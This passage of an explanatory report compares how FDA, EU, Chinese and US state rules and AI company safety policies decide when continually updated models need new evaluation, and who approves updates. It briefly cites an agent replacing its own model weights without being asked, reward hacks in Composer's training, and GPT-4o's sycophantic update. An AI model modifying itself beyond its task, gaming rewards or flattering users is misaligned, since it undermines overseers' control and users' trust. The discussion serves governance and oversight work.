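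- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again, as long as it follows the protocol. Plans are optional and the guidance isn't binding, but departing from an authorised plan can make the device illegal to sell.

The FDA's recommended tests resemble a strict release gate. The manufacturer keeps test data away from the model's developers and compares each update with both the original device and the last modified version to guard against bio-creep. If an update misses a pass mark, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the update, unless the cause is unrelated to the plan. The FDA also suggests that manufacturers explain how they will keep repeated use of the same test data from biasing the results,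 and state whether they have criteria for a rollback.

One of the agency's hypothetical examples is software that warns hospital staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to reduce false alarms and ship the update if the retrained version's sensitivity passes a non-inferiority test against the original device. If the retrained model can also predict instability in advance, the manufacturer must apply again before advertising that ability, because the plan didn't include it.

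A manufacturer can ship a change listed in its plan without a new application only if it follows the protocol. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new application. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too.

This approach suits slow updates better than fast ones. Only patients who become unstable count towards sensitivity. If 10% of the software's results change, ruling out a two-point loss in sensitivity takes about 1,500 such patients. If 5% of monitored patients become unstable, the manufacturer needs records from about 30,000 people, which is a month of data from hospitals that together monitor 1,000 new patients a day. A developer could not collect that much new data every five hours.

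### Has the FDA authorised a device that keeps learning?

The rules do not forbid devices that retrain and update themselves during use, but there seems to be no public example of an authorised one. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials confirmed that change control plans can cover devices that learn continuously, and suggested setting boundaries on what automatic updates may change. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning". Marketed devices are still generally locked, according to Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) in *AEGIS*.

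Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The public also learns little about how the plans work. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reviewed the public summaries for 34 radiology devices and found no mention of continuous performance monitoring or predefined triggers for retraining. The plans themselves may include both, but they are confidential, so outsiders can't check.

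The FDA is further behind on language models. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found no sign that the agency had authorised any device based on generative AI. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might do so. Under one proposal, it would accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The manufacturer would periodically repeat the original tests, and clinicians would review samples of real use. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to accept it in practice.

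The discussion paper also covers medical products that depend on another company's language model, which that company may update. The FDA is considering whether to evaluate the finished product as users will encounter it rather than the underlying model alone (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). That seems right, because a harmless update to a general chatbot could break a medical product built on it. It also means the manufacturer needs to know when the underlying model changes.

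China is stricter about learning during use but has a weaker test for retraining. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, its regulator does not allow adaptive learning in devices in use. A manufacturer can retrain a model on new data without registering it again if its performance doesn't differ significantly from that of the last registered version. Comparing against the last registered version prevents small changes from adding up unnoticed. But the rule doesn't make the manufacturer show that performance is unchanged, and a small test could miss a real difference, so the regulator would also need to require a large enough test.

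### A trial of automatic approval

Afdideh and colleagues built a system, AEGIS, that turns rules like the FDA's into automatic decisions. They tested it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which they retrained ten times. AEGIS compared each retrained version with fixed minimum scores and with the first model's performance.

The first model detected 72.3% of sepsis cases. A later candidate detected 70.2%, well above the 66% minimum, and would have passed if the system had checked only minimum scores. But the system also limited the drop from the first model to 1.5 points. The candidate had dropped 2.1 points, so the system sent it to clinicians for review.

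The reference didn't prevent specificity from falling. Two rounds later, the system approved a candidate with a specificity of 85.6%, compared with 93.3% for the first model. That raises the share of patients without sepsis who set off a false alarm from 6.7% to 14.4%. The candidate passed because it detected more sepsis cases and the minimum specificity was only 60%. Hospitals might welcome that trade-off, but someone should choose it deliberately and set a limit on each measure that matters.

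AEGIS also evaluates the released model separately from the candidate. In the worst case, it rejects the candidate and raises an alarm about the released model, leaving no safe model to serve. The researchers produced this case by corrupting the data, and they describe all their thresholds as illustrative. Even so, the case shows why a release plan needs a fallback if the released model also fails.

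### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act says that providers of high-risk systems must carry out a conformity assessment before release, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Article 43(4) lets a system that continues to learn after release change without a new assessment if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

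An unplanned change requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", meaning that it affects whether the system complies or alters its intended purpose. Each change is compared with the system as originally assessed, so a series of small updates should not escape the rule just because each is small. In practice, whether a change counts as planned depends largely on how precisely the provider described its planned changes, since a description such as "the model will improve with use" could cover almost anything. Afdideh and colleagues find that the meaning of substantial modification is still unclear, and that the EU has no equivalent of the FDA's procedure for approving a plan.

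Medical device manufacturers must also follow EU device law, which does not explicitly address self-learning algorithms. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* warns that this gap may lead manufacturers to freeze their models.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. Live training creates this risk, but the rule doesn't cover an ordinary coding assistant because it isn't a high-risk system.

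EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the start would move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Before releasing such a model, the developer assesses its severe risks and sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why those risks are acceptable.

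The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe that a change has materially undermined this explanation, for example because further training has made the model more capable. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. A loop that releases a checkpoint every five hours could release about 870 in six months.

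The code requires less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must create no materially different risks and score at most negligibly higher than the reference on quick tests of dangerous capabilities. The reference model must generally have undergone a full assessment itself. This requirement limits how far a series of small changes can drift, as a fixed reference version does.

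A company that retrains somebody else's general-purpose model may have few duties under these rules. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, it normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and a single live update would use far less.

Computing power is a poor guide to how much an update learned during deployment matters. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that measures taken during the original training become less reliable if a model gains abilities through use. Audits before release have the same weakness. If each user's copy learned separately, there would be at least as many models as users, which Wilf-Townsend thinks could end regulation aimed at individual models. The problem is smaller for a shared model like Composer, because a regulator can still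 ask which checkpoint everyone is using.

### What triggers a new evaluation under company policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a trigger well suited to frequent updates. From October 2024, it required a comprehensive assessment when a model had become notably more capable than the last one assessed this way. Anthropic defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment.

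The starting point makes a large difference. Suppose each five-hour update is equivalent to a 1% increase in effective compute. Compared with the previous release, no update comes anywhere near a fourfold increase. Compared with the last fully assessed model, the total reaches it after

$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 1.01} \approx 139 \text{ updates},$$

or about 29 days.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, relies more on a regular schedule. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and if it deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it explains how the risks have changed. Small updates can't delay the next report, but hundreds of checkpoints could ship before it appears.

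OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models and any incremental update with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. It sets no numerical threshold for the increase and no baseline to measure it from. An increase that the company expected, or one spread over many updates, might not count.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of retesting models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the September 2025 framework, the company instead reassesses a model when it judges that a later version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. This is more flexible, which is useful because a small amount of training can sometimes have a large effect, but it is harder for outsiders to tell when a new assessment was due.

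All three policies mainly cover severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Their capability triggers probably would not have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, because it made the model worse without making it more capable. A developer whose model keeps learning during deployment therefore needs a separate trigger for changes in behaviour, such as a rise in deception or a fall in refusals since the last full evaluation.

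### California, New York and Amodei's proposals

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they decide when a modification is substantial. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, was amended to take much the same approach.

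A developer could therefore choose a definition that no single update would meet. But it would have to publish the definition, and a regulator or journalist could ask why hundreds of updates had never together amounted to a substantial modification. Both laws would be much stronger on this point if they required developers to measure changes from the last version they reported on.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for stricter federal rules. The proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. A routine live update would not trigger the wait. A long series of updates could also add up to a much stronger model without triggering it, unless each new version is compared with the last model that completed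 the wait.

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let established companies shape the rules to their own advantage. The objection has some merit when updates are frequent, because thorough tests are already expensive to repeat and a fixed cost for each assessment burdens small developers much more than large ones. The problem would be smaller if developers had to pay for a full assessment only once the accumulated changes to a model were large enough to need one.

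The table compares the triggers.

| Rule or policy | What triggers a new assessment or application | Where the count starts | Could many small updates avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | A significant change outside the plan, or a departure from its protocol | The original device and the last modified version | Unlikely, if the tests are large enough |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | The original assessment | Only if the planned changes are described too broadly |
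| EU code of practice | A change that undermines the case for accepting the risks | The last report | Generally for up to six months |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A significantly more capable model, or the next scheduled report | The last risk report | For three to six months |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | An unexpectedly significant increase in capability | Not specified | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | Not specified | Possibly |
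| California's SB 53 | A substantial modification | The developer decides | Yes, if its definition allows |

### Who should decide

The team that trains an update should not also approve it. Its members want their work to ship, and they may know the tests well enough to tailor the update to them. OpenAI's framework gives some independence to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence on severe risks, but the group only makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. GPT-4o showed the danger of a purely advisory role, when OpenAI released an update because its metrics were good, despite testers' doubts.

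A person can't carefully review and approve every update when a new one arrives every five hours. At half an hour each, a month's 144 updates would take 72 hours to review, at all times of day. Most would look almost identical, so the reviewer would soon be approving them out of habit.

The FDA's approach divides the work better. People outside the training team approve a plan that sets the tests, the margins and the kinds of change allowed. Software applies the plan to each candidate. If a result is inconclusive or a change falls outside the plan, a person decides. The training team can propose a new margin but can't approve it. Any change to the reward signal should probably go to a person too, since both of Composer's reward hacks came from flaws in the reward.

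The same separation should apply to software. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), an agent with access to a model's weights and a deployment path replaced its own model without being asked.

Customised models make responsibility less clear. Wilf-Townsend imagines an insurance agent who, by using a learning tool, gradually teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent didn't intend the change and probably knows far less about how to detect it than the companies that built the tool. For the same reason, a developer that hosts a version that learns from one customer's staff should keep control of the gate, though the customer could still have the right to refuse an update.

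### Records, notices and versions that stay fixed

*LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* recommends recording the reason for each change, who approved it and how it affected later behaviour. For a live training loop, the record should also identify the parent checkpoint, the training data, the reward code and any tests not run on the candidate. Software can record nearly all of this.

Customers need much less detail. For devices with a change control plan, the FDA recommends telling users what has changed, how well the device now performs and how they will hear about later updates. Eglovitch reports that, of the devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to labels or instructions, 33% used messages in the product and 30% used direct contact with users. None of these methods would work well several times a day. A coding company could instead publish a running list of checkpoints,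 send a monthly summary, and contact customers promptly about a serious fault or a change that might break their software.

Some customers will want a version that does not change. A bank may have tested its own tools with one checkpoint, and a researcher may need to repeat an experiment. Companies that sell model access through an API often offer dated versions for this reason. The FDA likewise suggests considering whether users can opt out of an update.

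A fixed version also has drawbacks, because it keeps its known faults, takes up servers and produces no on-policy data for the current model. A developer could limit these drawbacks by offering one thoroughly tested checkpoint each month and supporting it for perhaps six months. The same checkpoint could be the reference version for later updates and a rollback target, and because customers would be using it every day, the developer would know it still worked.
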